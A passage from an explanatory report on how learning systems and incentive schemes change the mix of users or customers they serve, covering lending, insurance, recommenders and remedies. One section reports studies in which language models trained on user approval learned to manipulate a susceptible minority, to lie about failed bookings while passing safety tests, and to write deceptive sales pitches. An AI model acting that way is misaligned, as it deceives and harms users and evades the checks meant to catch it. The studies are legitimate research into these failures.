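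In both simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was small groups with frequent copying. With ten learners and copying at every step, agents in the second test still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. When the system recommended an article to a user, users of the same type became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them. Their interest in similar articles also grew slightly. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with an outer loop and 20 without.

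With the outer loop, the system became accurate sooner, and both its user base and its users' interests changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up the whole user base. Context swapping had no noticeable effect on these changes with the outer loop, and without it mainly made learning harder. The researchers suggest that context swapping does not suit this setting because the copies begin with the same users but drift apart, so a recommender that does well in one copy may do badly in another. To use it, a real operator would also need several user bases that did not influence one another.

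The simulation cannot show how much real recommenders change their users, because the researchers built these changes into it. It shows only that an outer loop can add to these changes. Below about 60 per cent accuracy, systems with the outer loop caused less change than those without it. The results also depended on user numbers changing faster than users' interests.

New arrivals helped keep the groups balanced in Hashimoto and colleagues' model, but they can also make the loss of users worse. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates a service where poorly served users leave and newcomers who resemble the remaining users replace them. The user base starts as a fair sample of the population, evenly split between two groups, but becomes lopsided.

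### Learning only from the people accepted

A lender's own decisions can also distort its view of the population. When a borrower it approved defaults, it sees the mistake and can correct its model, but it never finds out when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Its mistaken refusals can therefore persist however often it retrains the model.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how far this can go. In their example, 10 per cent of applicants belong to one group and 90 per cent to another, and everyone would repay. The lender's model estimates the chance of repayment as

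1 / (1 + *e*^(−θ*x*))

where *x* is 1 for the small group and −1 for the large one, and θ is a number, zero or higher, that the lender learns from its data. The lender approves anyone with an estimate of at least 50 per cent.

If θ starts at 1, the lender's estimates of repayment are 73 per cent for the small group and 27 per cent for the large one, so it approves only the small group. They all repay, and retraining on their records raises θ. When θ reaches 3, the estimates are 95 and 5 per cent. The lender is now more certain that the large group will default, although it has lent to none of them. If it could see whether each person would have repaid, retraining would set θ to 0, and it would approve everyone.

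A manager rewarded for a low default rate would have a perfect record while turning away 90 per cent of the good borrowers. The whole problem comes from which records the lender sees, since the applicants in this example do not change their behaviour or stop applying. The growing certainty depends on using a single number for both groups, because favourable evidence about one then counts as unfavourable evidence about the other. A model with separate estimates would avoid that mistake but would still have no data to correct a low estimate for the large group.

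Lenders that test a credit-scoring model only on accepted borrowers can also overestimate how well it works, because those borrowers are mostly the applicants an earlier model scored as safest. Approving a random sample of applicants is a direct but potentially costly way to get data on the others. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had such a sample from a lender of small loans, so they could test models on the full range of applicants.

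Lenders often try to guess how refused applicants would have repaid, which is called *reject inference*. In a simple version, the existing model labels the refused applicants as good or bad, and the lender trains a new model on these labels. The old model's mistakes then become part of the new model's data. Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more careful method, but concluded that reject inference could improve scoring models only modestly. They found it more promising to correct a model's *evaluation* for the missing applicants. When they used the corrected evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept, estimated profit rose by about 8 per cent.

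Valdrighi and colleagues suggest training for the worst case within a plausible range of repayment rates for refused applicants. In a lending simulation, this did almost as well as training with everyone's repayment records. The guarantee is weaker when the plausible range is wider, and a lender that has always refused a certain kind of applicant may have little basis for narrowing it.

Employers have the same problem, because they learn little about applicants they do not interview. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) uses a firm's past records to compare ways of choosing applicants to interview. The records describe every applicant, but they include offers and hiring outcomes only for those the firm interviewed. If an algorithm picks someone the firm did not interview, the researchers cannot directly check whether it was right.

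### When competing services divide up the users

People who leave one service may find another that suits them better. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) analyses several services that each learn from their current users, while groups of users move towards the services that make fewer errors for them. The services tend to specialize, and in nearly every stable outcome each group uses only one.

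Whether this is good for users depends partly on how the groups divide among the services. In an example adapted from Dean and colleagues, group A wants a setting of 0, group B wants 1 and group C wants 5. Dissatisfaction is the squared distance, as in the earlier example from Hashimoto and colleagues, and each service again chooses the average of the settings its users want. The table gives each group's dissatisfaction.

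| | One service | Two services, good split | Two services, bad split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 0.95 | 0.5 and 5 | 0 and 1.73 |
| Group A (45% of users) | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Group B (45%) | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Group C (10%) | 16.40 | 0 | 10.71 |
| Average | 2.05 | 0.23 | 1.31 |

In the good split, groups A and B share a service and group C has its own. In the bad split, group A has its own service and B and C share the other. Both splits are stable because no group would do better by switching. Users are better off on average with two services than with one, even in the bad split. But group B is worse off with two services in either split, because the single service happened to offer almost exactly what B wanted.

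Dean and colleagues prove that the total error across all users never rises as groups and services adjust to each other, but it may still settle far above the lowest possible level. Finding the best division of users among services is a form of a well-known clustering problem that is hard for computers to solve, so services that only improve results for their current users are unlikely to find it reliably. In a simulation with 50 groups, the researchers repeatedly split one service into two and let users move. Total error fell as the number of services grew, but some groups ended up with more errors than before.

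They also simulated three services that predicted commuting times for six racial groups in California census data. The groups ranged from 1.2 to 61 per cent of the people. Each group ended up with a single service. More accurate predictions may justify this in some cases, but it would be a poor outcome for an operator that wanted to serve everyone.

A service can also specialize so much that it cannot attract anyone new. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) call this the *overspecialization trap* in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*. People outside a service's usual audience avoid it because it works badly for them, so it never collects the data it needs to improve. They assume that some choices depend on quality and others on habit or brand loyalty. When habit or loyalty decides at least half of the choices, a service may do extremely badly for the whole population, even though a single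 model could serve everyone well.

This result is compatible with the earlier one because the two papers measure different things. Dean and colleagues count the errors people experience at the services they use. Narang and colleagues test each service on everyone, including people who avoid it. A service could do well on the first measure and badly on the second, and the problem would not show up in its own accuracy figures.

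Narang and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem using census records for 38,221 people in Alabama. Five simulated services learned to predict whether people had jobs. One was right for only about 60 per cent of the whole population. When it also learned from its rivals' predictions, its accuracy rose to about 78 per cent, within about one percentage point of a model trained on everybody. In a related test, about 50 such predictions were enough to reach a similar accuracy. But the service generally knew which rival each person preferred, and the researchers had assigned these preferences with a clustering algorithm instead of observing real choices.

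### Language models trained on users' approval

Companies can train language models on signs of approval from users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users who gave positive or negative feedback. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training.

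In one set of conversations, users asked a chatbot therapist for support with plans such as taking drugs or stealing. Most users preferred sound advice, but a minority gave better feedback when the chatbot encouraged them. The chatbot learned to identify this minority from cues in their descriptions. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, it encouraged their harmful plans while still giving the others appropriate advice.

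Average scores did not reveal the problem. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, and could make the model look safer on the tests.

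They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, with mixed results. In one task, the chatbot had to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. Under ordinary training on feedback, it learned to lie to users that their booking had gone through. With the filter, it stopped lying about this but learned to talk users out of booking.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat different users differently, but not that this changes who uses it. The researchers fixed the share of susceptible users in advance, and nobody could join or leave. In a real service, people who liked being encouraged might stay longer than people who wanted sound advice, so treating them differently could change the mix of users. To favour the first group because they stay longer, a model would have to learn from results over a long period. When Williams and colleagues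 tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, the training was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much beyond what they saw with one or two turns.

### AI systems that sell, campaign and set prices

Language models may also learn to win customers by misleading them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, each with their own biography, chose between pairs of messages, and training reinforced the messages the majority preferred.

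The researchers checked both models for five kinds of harmful content, such as false product claims and disinformation. Training made the harmful content more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and content type. But the large percentage increases they report often start from low rates. One headline result, a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, means the share of misleading sales pitches rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. One model's rate of disinformation in social media posts nearly tripled, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, but the other model's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

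More deception did not always come with more sales. The model with the largest relative increase in misleading sales pitches, from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, barely improved at winning customers.

El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. They said which description would make them more likely to buy, but did not buy anything. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product information did not mention the material. A real shop using that description might attract buyers who wanted silicone and then returned the case. The experiment could not detect this, because the same 20 simulated people judged the messages throughout and did nothing after choosing.

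Newer work on AI agents in commerce also leaves this question open. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tests a language model as a merchant that makes an offer to each of 24 simulated customers in every round. The model has to infer their preferences from which offers win. Half of the customers change their preferences partway through, but the same 24 remain throughout, so the test doesn't cover changes in who the customers are.

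*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) studies AI systems that buy from sellers with complicated prices. Some real customers would use such a system, while others would compare offers themselves or follow a platform's recommendation. A seller's best way of presenting its prices depends on how many customers of each kind it has and how much it earns from them. These proportions cannot be estimated from the study's data, which include no human buyers and no population of people who use AI agents.

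None of these studies measures whether an AI agent changes the mix of people it serves. The closest evidence from systems already in use comes from advertising platforms. Braun and Schwartz describe how the platforms' algorithms show different advertisements to different mixes of users. This shows that such software can select an audience, but not whether the customers it brings in are worth less to the advertiser.

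## Warning signs and tests for a worsening population

An advertiser can learn what its new customers are worth by waiting a few years, but by then it has paid to acquire all of them. Several signs of a worsening population appear sooner, some within days of a new offer. The early signs are less certain because they show who the offer attracts, but not what those people will cost or how much revenue they will bring in.

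### The first days and weeks

Before an insurer launches new prices, it can check whether they are likely to attract customers who cost more to insure. A *double lift chart* sorts past customers by how much the new price differs from the current one, then compares both prices with what each group cost. If the customers who would get the largest price cuts cost more than their new prices would cover, the new prices will probably attract expensive customers. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) used this method on two sets of insurance data to compare ways of making prices fairer. Prices based on a standard statistical model tended to attract low-risk customers, while those based on XGBoost, a machine-learning method that predicted claims more accurately, tended to attract high-risk ones. The chart only predicts who would come, because nobody in the data was offered the new prices.

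Once an offer is out, the earliest warning sign is a response rate that rises fastest in the least valuable group. To detect this, the operator needs to know how many people in each group received the offer and how many accepted. The subscription company could have tried its 30-dollar discount on 1,000 loyal people and 1,000 bargain-seekers, and offered the full price to another 1,000 of each. It would have expected about 50 loyal people to sign up with the discount and 40 without, and about 60 bargain-seekers with it and 10 without. In a trial of this size, the difference among loyal people could easily be chance, but the difference among bargain-seekers would be clear. The company would need a way to recognize bargain-seekers in advance, such as their past purchases, and the trial would not show whether they were worth having as customers.

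The operator can also compare the people who apply with the people it approached. In 1996 guidance, the OCC, an American bank regulator, defined adverse selection as a difference in average credit prospects between the people who respond to an offer and the population the bank targeted. This test needs only information from before the offer, so the new terms cannot have caused any difference it finds. In the card trials that Agarwal and colleagues studied, people who accepted worse offers had poorer credit records, a sign of adverse selection.

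The comparison is harder when customers find the operator themselves. The FDIC's *Marketing and Acquisition* (2007), guidance from the agency that insures American bank deposits, warns that online marketing often relies on people seeking out the bank and may lead to adverse selection. A bank without a mailing list has no targeted population to compare its applicants with, so it has to use earlier applicants.

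Bank examiners also watch for cruder signs. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* lists rapid growth in card lending, looser standards that bring in riskier customers, and product models that are unproven or that the bank has changed without testing them long enough. None of these proves that the population has worsened, but an examiner can spot them before any loan goes bad.

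### Comparing cohorts at the same age

A *cohort*, which lenders call a vintage, is a group of customers who joined in the same period. The test compares cohorts at the same age, for example six months after joining, and needs only joining dates and later results.

Overall averages can hide a bad cohort. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 one-year loans every six months. Normally 2 per cent are overdue after six months and 6 per cent at the end of the year, so at each half-yearly count 80 of 2,000 loans, or 4 per cent, are overdue. The lender then makes 4,000 loans through a new offer, and 3 per cent of these are overdue after six months. At the next count, 180 of 5,000 loans, or 3.6 per cent, are overdue. The lender's record seems to have improved, although the new loans are overdue at one and a half times the usual rate for their age. If the lender makes another 4,000 such loans and 9 per cent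 of the first 4,000 are overdue by the end of their year, the overall rate rises to 6 per cent at the following count.

Experian's *Using maturation curves in early lifecycle treatment strategy, Part 2* describes a bank where two cohorts a year had far more overdue accounts than the others. The dates of these cohorts led the bank's adviser to their source, mailings aimed mostly at people outside the area of the bank's branches. Everyone on the mailing lists had an acceptable credit record, but the best prospects apparently preferred a local bank, while weaker ones accepted because they could not get such a good deal nearby. This explanation is a guess, and the case is one anecdote from a company that sells credit data.

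A growing gap between early and late measures is a related sign. Suppose 70 per cent of the subscription company's loyal customers and 10 per cent of its bargain-seekers are still subscribers after six months. The discount raises sign-ups by 120 per cent, from 500 to 1,100, but six-month subscribers by only 41 per cent, from 290 to 410. The company can see this only if it links each later result to the original sign-up. The sign is also useful only if the early measure previously predicted the later one, which was not true of the short-run outcomes in the JTPA training programme.

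Often the last sign to appear is that results improve while the operator accepts or keeps fewer people. A simple check is to compare the people who remain with their own earlier records. When four dissatisfied customers out of ten left, the average rating rose from 6 to 8, but the six who stayed had averaged 8 all along, so their satisfaction had not changed. This check does not show what happened to the four who left.

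### Re-weighting to the old mix

Once a decline is visible, the operator needs to know how much of it comes from a change in the mix of customers. *Re-weighting* calculates what the new average would have been if each type of customer had kept its old share. This requires the number of customers of each type before and after the change, and the new value of each type.

| | Full price | Discount, actual mix | Discount, old mix |
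|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal share of customers | 80% | 45.5% | 80% |
| Value of each loyal customer | $120 | $90 | $90 |
| Value of each bargain-seeker | −$15 | −$45 | −$45 |
| Average value per customer | $93 | $16.4 | $63 |

The re-weighted average is 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 45, or 63 dollars. So the discount accounts for 30 dollars of the fall, and the change in the mix accounts for the other 46.6.

Re-weighting works only for types the operator can observe. Suppose the company cannot tell loyal customers from bargain-seekers but knows who arrived through a coupon site. Of the loyal customers, 20 per cent arrive that way, compared with 80 per cent of bargain-seekers. Coupon users made up 32 per cent of customers at full price and about 53 per cent with the discount. With the discount, the average coupon user is worth minus 21.7 dollars and the average customer from elsewhere 58.8 dollars. Re-weighting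 to the old share of coupon users gives an average of about 33 dollars, so the company would attribute only 17 dollars of the fall to the change in mix and 60 to the discount.

Re-weighting by coupon-site use reveals a little over a third of the selection effect. The rest looks like a treatment effect because the share of bargain-seekers has risen among both coupon users and other customers. If the company had recorded only something unrelated to type, such as the day of the week people joined, re-weighting would have found no selection.

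Re-weighting also fails if one of the old types has disappeared. A company with no loyal customers left has no new results for them, so it must guess how they would have fared.

### The positive correlation test

An operator that cannot observe customers' types can look for signs of them in customers' choices. If customers know more about their own risk than an insurer does, those who buy more cover should have more accidents than others who look the same to the insurer. Chiappori and Salanié (2000) developed the best-known version of this *positive correlation test* in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*.

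The simplest form of the test sorts drivers into cells by the traits that determine their prices, such as age, region and type of car. Suppose one cell contains 600 drivers with broad cover and 400 with the legal minimum. If 60 of the first group and 40 of the second have accidents, both rates are 10 per cent, and there is no sign of hidden types. If 72 and 28 do, the rates are 12 and 7 per cent, and hidden types are one possible reason for the difference. Another form uses the insurer's pricing data to predict each driver's cover and accidents, then checks whether drivers who bought more cover than predicted also had more accidents than predicted.

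Chiappori and Salanié applied the test to French drivers who had held a licence for one to three years. Cohen and Siegelman (2010), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, report that in all five versions of the test, drivers who were more likely to make a claim did not buy more cover.

One explanation is that new drivers do not yet know how safe they are. Alma Cohen's study of an Israeli insurer is consistent with this. Among drivers with less than three years' experience, she too found no link between cover and accidents. Among more experienced drivers who had recently joined the insurer, those who chose a low deductible made 36 per cent more claims on average than those who chose the standard one. People with bad claims records were also more likely to switch insurers, and Israeli insurers at the time could not check a new customer's record with other insurers.

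Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, later found a positive correlation in French data, so the earlier French result does not settle the question even for France. Cohen and Siegelman conclude from their wider survey that selection exists in some markets and groups of customers but not in others, so an operator should test its own customers instead of relying on results from elsewhere.

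The test requires data on each customer's choice, their later claims and every trait that affects the price. Leaving out one of these traits can produce a false correlation or hide a real one. For example, riskier people who face higher prices may buy no more cover than anyone else. An analyst who cannot see the price difference may wrongly conclude that they would not buy more at the same price.

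### The unused-observables test

An operator often has information that it does not use to set its terms. Finkelstein and Poterba (2014), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information Using "Unused Observables" in Insurance Markets*, propose looking for a trait that predicts both how much insurance people buy and how risky they turn out to be, after accounting for the traits used in pricing. If such a trait exists, customers can select on it as if the insurer did not know it.

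Finkelstein and Poterba tested this on 52,824 British annuities that one company sold between 1988 and 1998. An annuity pays an income for life, so the customers who live longest cost the company the most. The company set prices by age and sex alone, although it also knew its customers' postcodes. Finkelstein and Poterba matched each postcode to census figures for the surrounding ward, an area with about 9,000 residents.

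The wards predicted how long people lived. Consider a man who bought an annuity at 65 in 1994 and was still alive in 1998. In a ward with an average share of educated residents, he had a 10.7 per cent chance of dying within the next five years. In a ward where that share was one standard deviation higher, he had a 9.7 per cent chance. People in the more educated wards also bought larger annuities. For each extra percentage point of educated residents, the first year's payment was about 1.6 to 2.7 per cent higher. (The paper's text gives a much smaller effect, which seems to be a slip in converting its own estimates.)

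Both conditions therefore held, and the company was attracting more business from people who would cost it more. In the following decade, British insurers began using postcodes to set annuity prices.

The unused-observables test still works when people differ in how cautious they are. In the positive correlation test, cautious customers who buy a lot of cover and have few accidents can cancel out risky ones. The unused-observables test only requires a trait that is linked to both demand and risk, and the links may run in opposite directions. But failing to find such a trait proves little, because the operator may not have recorded the one that matters. Even in the British data, the wards did not fully explain the link between the annuities people chose and how long they lived, so customers were also selecting on something else.

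### Randomized offers

An operator can detect hidden types more directly by randomly sending different offers to similar people. If those who accept one offer later do worse than those who accept another, the offers caused the difference. To show that selection is the cause, the operator must also give both groups the same final terms, as Karlan and Zinman did in South Africa with a surprise interest rate.

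Insurers can sometimes skip this step. In their 2021 review, Einav and colleagues explain that a premium affects who buys a policy but should hardly affect the claims of people who already hold it. Researchers can therefore vary the premium and see how the average cost of covering the buyers changes, as in the Alcoa study. A lender cannot skip the step, because its interest rate also affects repayment.

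The main drawback is the number of people required. A lender needs about 4,400 borrowers from each of two offers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in default from 12 to 14 per cent between them at the usual standard of statistical significance. In the South African experiment, about 7.6 per cent of letters led to a loan. At that rate the lender would have to send nearly 59,000 letters for each offer, slightly more than Karlan and Zinman sent in total. A smaller trial may fail to detect selection even when it is present.

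### False alarms

Moral hazard is the best-known source of false alarms. Drivers with more cover may have more accidents because they take less care, and the positive correlation test cannot distinguish this from selection. The unused-observables test cannot do so by itself either, but outside evidence can help. British men in higher social classes were already more likely to survive to 55, and few could have had an annuity by that age, so annuities could not have caused the difference. Finkelstein and Poterba therefore interpret their result as evidence of selection.

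Terms can also change what people report. Suppose two groups of drivers each have ten accidents, four costing $300 and six costing $1,000. Drivers with a $200 deductible can claim for all ten, while those with a $500 deductible can claim for only six. The first group looks riskier, although their accidents were identical. Cohen avoided this by counting only accidents that cost more than the higher deductible, and repeated the analysis with only those that cost at least twice that deductible.

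Newcomers may also do worse just because they are new. Suppose a company keeps 60 per cent of its customers through their first year and 90 per cent in each later year. With 1,000 established customers and 500 new ones, it keeps 80 per cent overall. If it attracts 1,500 similar new customers instead, it keeps 72 per cent. A cohort comparison avoids mistaking this drop for a worsening population, because it compares newcomers' first-year retention with that of earlier customers.

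However, two cohorts reach the same age on different dates, and conditions may have changed in between. Experian's *Vintage Analysis Recent Findings* (2009) reports that American credit cards opened between 2005 and 2008 were more often at least 30 days overdue than older ones, and that those opened in the second quarter of 2007 did worst. Lenders may have been attracting riskier customers, but these accounts were also young during a financial crisis. Overdue card payments also vary by season, so a cohort that reaches six months in January may look different from one that reaches it in July.

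The best protection is to keep making the old offer to some people while others get the new one. Suppose the loyal share of new customers falls from 80 to 45 per cent in regions that get the discount, and from 80 to 70 per cent in regions that do not. The discount probably accounts for 25 points of the 35-point fall, and something else, such as a rival's closure, for the other 10.

Some alarms are due to chance. An operator that checks 20 groups of customers every month, using the usual 5 per cent threshold, should expect about one false alarm a month even if nothing has changed. When Karlan and Zinman checked whether their random interest rates were unrelated to clients' traits, 3 of 45 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. They also combined their measures of default into a single index to reduce the risk of such chance results.

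### Missed alarms

A test can end before the harm appears. In Ma's model, a new algorithm did well in a one-period trial and then slowly drove away the best users. Testers can address this by waiting longer or by predicting the long-run mix of users from how long each type stays.

Waiting helps only if the operator keeps track of the people who leave. Early research found that Americans with life insurance had lower death rates than those without, which seemed to rule out adverse selection. As Cohen and Siegelman recount, the economist Daifeng He pointed out that people who buy life insurance because they expect to die soon may die before a survey can count them. She followed people from the time they either bought a policy or didn't, and found that buyers were 19 per cent more likely to die over the next 12 years. A subscription company that studied only its current customers would likewise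 miss the people who took the discount and left.

The operator may also miss selection by checking the wrong customer choice. Finkelstein and Poterba (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, examined about 42,000 annuities from another British company. How long buyers lived had little relation to the size of their annuity but more to its other terms. People who chose an annuity that would continue paying their estate after an early death died sooner, while those who chose payments that rose over time lived longer. A company that checked only the size of each annuity would have missed most of the selection.

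Two kinds of selection can also cancel out, as risky and cautious buyers did in long-term care insurance. *Econometrics of Insurance with Multidimensional Types* (2024) shows how an insurer could estimate risk and caution separately from the cover each customer chooses and the number of claims they make.

Selection on traits that nobody records is the hardest to detect. Re-weighting, the unused-observables test, and comparing applicants with the people targeted all miss it. The positive correlation test may detect it, but only if customers act on the trait when they choose. Randomized offers and cohort comparisons can still reveal the damage through later results, but by then the operator has already taken on the customers.

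Even recorded traits can mislead if the agent does the recording, as the Indian loan officers did when they gave applicants inflated risk ratings.

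## Countermeasures and what each one costs

An operator that expects its population to worsen can change the offer to deter unwanted customers, change what it rewards the agent for, or limit the agent's choices. Each option has drawbacks, some of which often affect customers who did nothing wrong.

### Offers that make people sort themselves

Deposits, minimum contracts, deductibles and collateral make customers pay for things that unwanted customers are more likely to do, such as cancelling, claiming or defaulting. They work only if they cost unwanted customers more than wanted ones.

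At the subscription company, 70 per cent of loyal customers and 10 per cent of bargain-seekers are still subscribers after six months. Suppose one person of each type knows these odds and would gain 15 dollars by signing up, before any fee. Both would sign up if the joining fee were 10 dollars, and neither would if it were 16. No joining fee can separate them, because both would pay the same amount for the same gain. The company can separate them by charging a 20-dollar deposit and returning it to anyone still subscribed after six months. The loyal customer has a 30 per cent chance of losing the deposit, which is an expected loss of 6 dollars, and signs up. The bargain-seeker has an expected loss of 18 dollars, which is more than the gain, and doesn't sign up.

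Bester (1985), in *Screening vs. rationing in credit markets with imperfect information*, applied this idea to loans. A lender offers a menu of loans, each combining an interest rate with a collateral requirement, much like the insurers' menu in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model. Suppose a borrower can take a loan of 100 and choose between repaying 130 with no collateral and repaying 110 with collateral worth 90. Safe projects fail 5 per cent of the time and risky ones 20 per cent, and a borrower whose project fails loses any collateral but owes nothing more.

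| | Safe borrower | Risky borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving from the lower rate | 19 | 16 |
| Average loss of collateral | 4.5 | 18 |
| Better choice | Collateral | No collateral |

If the lender asked for only 50 in collateral, the risky borrower would expect to lose 10 and would take the cheaper loan too. The lender would then get back 98 on average for each 100 it lent to risky borrowers.

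*Screening vs. Rationing* (Clemenz, 1986) quotes Bester's earlier claim that competing banks with such menus would reject nobody. In a later model, from *Collateral and Rationing* (Besanko and Thakor, 1987), competing banks use collateral to sort borrowers but may still turn some away, and a bank with no competitors never uses collateral.

*Screening good borrowers* (Comeig, Del Brio and Fernández, 2010) tested Bester's model on 323 loans that Spanish banks made to small businesses between 1982 and 1998. Of these, 172 had real-estate collateral and a low interest rate, and 151 had no collateral and a high rate. The businesses that pledged collateral defaulted less, as the model predicts. But collateral also gives borrowers a reason to repay, so this does not show that they were safer to begin with.

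*Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021) reports an experiment in Uganda that separated the two effects. The researchers worked with a company that sells home solar systems on credit and can switch them off remotely. The company offered school-fee loans to existing customers. Some customers could get the loan only if they let the company switch off their system when they fell behind on payments, while others got the same loan without this condition. A third group accepted the condition and then learned that the company had dropped it.

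With the condition, 44 per cent of customers accepted the loan, compared with 51 per cent without it. The share who repaid in full was 19 percentage points higher. About a third of the improvement in repayment came from changes in who accepted the loan, and two-thirds from changes in how borrowers behaved.

Switching off a household's solar system earns the lender nothing directly, so the threat works only because losing power hurts the borrower. The median household with such a loan had its system locked for 50 of the first 200 days, though some households may have skipped payments on days they did not need power. Even with the threat, the company lost money on the weakest third of these borrowers.

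### When a deposit shuts out the poor

A deposit also sorts people by how much cash they have. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. Half have 1,000 dollars in savings, half have none, and one in five people in each group would default. If the lender requires a 1,000-dollar deposit, 500 applicants remain, and one in five of them would still default. The lender loses half its business without lowering its default rate, and 400 people without savings who would have repaid get no loan.

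Real deposits keep out some good customers as well as some bad ones. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2010), in *Contract Pricing in Consumer Credit Markets*, studied an American used-car company whose customers had low incomes or poor credit records. Among buyers who made only the minimum down payment, 67 per cent defaulted, compared with 56 per cent of those who paid more. A higher minimum would therefore keep out some bad borrowers, but it would also keep out some of the 33 per cent who paid the minimum and did not default. Buyers were much more sensitive to the down payment than to the price of the car, which they could finance, so many were probably short of cash. Einav and colleagues estimate that setting the minimum by each applicant's credit risk would raise profit by 22 per cent over a uniform minimum.

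In *Credit Access, Selection, and Incentives in a Market for Asset-Collateralized Loans*, Jack, Kremer and colleagues (2023) studied a Kenyan dairy cooperative that offered nearly 2,000 farmers loans for rainwater tanks. A tank cost about 320 dollars, or a fifth of a household's annual consumption. The lender's usual terms required a deposit of a third of the loan and guarantors for the rest, and only 2.4 per cent of farmers accepted. When the deposit was 25 per cent and the tank itself secured the remainder, 27.3 per cent accepted, and 44.3 per cent accepted when the deposit was 4 per cent.

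The cooperative had to repossess only one of the 224 tanks it financed on the easiest terms, and it recovered what the farmer owed. The usual terms had shut out about 95 per cent of the farmers who wanted a loan, almost none of whom would have cost the lender money. Jack and colleagues found at most a small selection effect on measures such as late payment. The cooperative later lowered its standard deposit to 20 per cent. An asset bought with the loan can replace savings that a poor borrower does not have, but the result does not show that lenders can do without collateral, because the tank itself was collateral.

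In the model of *Collateral, Rationing, and Government Intervention in Credit Markets*, public lending to people whom banks refuse makes banks refuse more people. This is probably because the chance of refusal helps to stop risky borrowers from posing as safe ones, and borrowers have less to lose from refusal when they can get a subsidized loan instead.

An agent who earns a fee per sign-up has an incentive to get around these measures. A marketer could pay the customer's deposit out of the fee, and a car dealer could raise the price of the car and lend the buyer the down payment. The operator then has to check whose money it was. Deposits and long contracts also put off people who are unsure, including those who would have found they liked the product. Some wanted customers will also lose their deposits, as three in ten loyal customers do in the subscription example.

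### Paying the agent later

The subscription company could also leave the offer unchanged and change the marketer's pay. At 20 dollars per sign-up, the discount raised the marketer's income from 10,000 to 22,000 dollars. If the company instead paid 34.50 dollars for each customer who stayed at least six months, the marketer would earn about 10,000 dollars at full price, for 290 customers, and about 14,100 with the discount, for 410. The marketer would still prefer the discount, because this pay doesn't depend on how much the discount costs the company. If the company paid 21.5 per cent of its customers' total value, the discount would cut the marketer's income from 10,000 to less than 4,000 dollars.

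Alternatively, the company can pay the marketer immediately and reclaim the money if the customer leaves early (a *clawback*). The marketer gets the money sooner but has to be able to repay it.

Delaying payment is expensive if the agent is less patient than the operator. If a marketer discounts the future at 20 per cent a year, the company would have to promise 173 dollars in three years to replace an immediate payment of 100. If the company's own discount rate is 5 per cent, that promise costs it the equivalent of 149 dollars now. The marketer also bears the risk of events outside their control, such as a later price rise that drives customers away.

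Regulators have required banks to delay bonuses, which can backfire, as Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp show in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (2015). In their model, an agent wins customers and decides how carefully to check them, and the results of careless checking appear only gradually. If the bank was paying an immediate bonus just for winning customers, a compulsory delay leads it to base the bonus on how those customers turn out, so the agent checks more carefully. But if the bank was already paying only for good results, the delay makes careful checking more expensive to reward, and the bank may accept less careful checking.

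A later paper, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), concludes that very strict delay requirements always backfire, and that moderate ones help reliably only if the manager has good enough opportunities elsewhere. Both papers are about rules that a regulator imposes, whereas an operator that sets its own delay can stop where more information is no longer worth the wait.

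Australian life insurance gives some idea of how agents respond to when they are paid. The financial regulator, ASIC (2014), found that high upfront commissions were more strongly correlated with advice that broke the rules. The trade publication ifa's *Born again* reports that ASIC also found cancellations rose sharply once policies were more than 12 months old. An adviser can earn a second commission by moving a client to a new policy, so a clawback that expires after a year would give the adviser a reason to wait until then to do so. But ASIC had other explanations too, and Money Management's *Churning over old problems* quotes one of them, that premiums rise with age and become hard to afford.

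Insurers had considered longer clawbacks. *The life insurance commissions journey*, a history by the advisers' association FAAA, describes an industry plan for a two-year clawback period, then a three-year one, that was never carried out. Reforms that began in 2018 reduced first-year commission rates by about a third by 2021. Lapse rates for policies sold by advisers then fell, especially in the first two years of a policy, although other changes could have contributed.

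Results were mixed for policies that insurers sell directly. ASIC's *Dear CEO letter improving the direct sale of life insurance* reports that the lapse rate for death cover fell from 14.1 to 12.1 per cent after 2018, and that some companies now link sales agents' pay to compliance and customer satisfaction. But the rate of disputes more than doubled over the same period (ASIC, 2025), which a company that paid its agents only for preventing cancellations would have missed.

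### Predicting long-term value from early signs

An operator that cannot wait can reward the agent for predicted results. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019) set out a method for this in *The Surrogate Index*:

1. Take earlier customers with long records, and estimate how their eventual value depended on early signs, such as how much they used the service in the first month.
2. Record the same signs for new customers, and use the estimates to predict their value.
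3. Compare the predicted values of people who received different offers.

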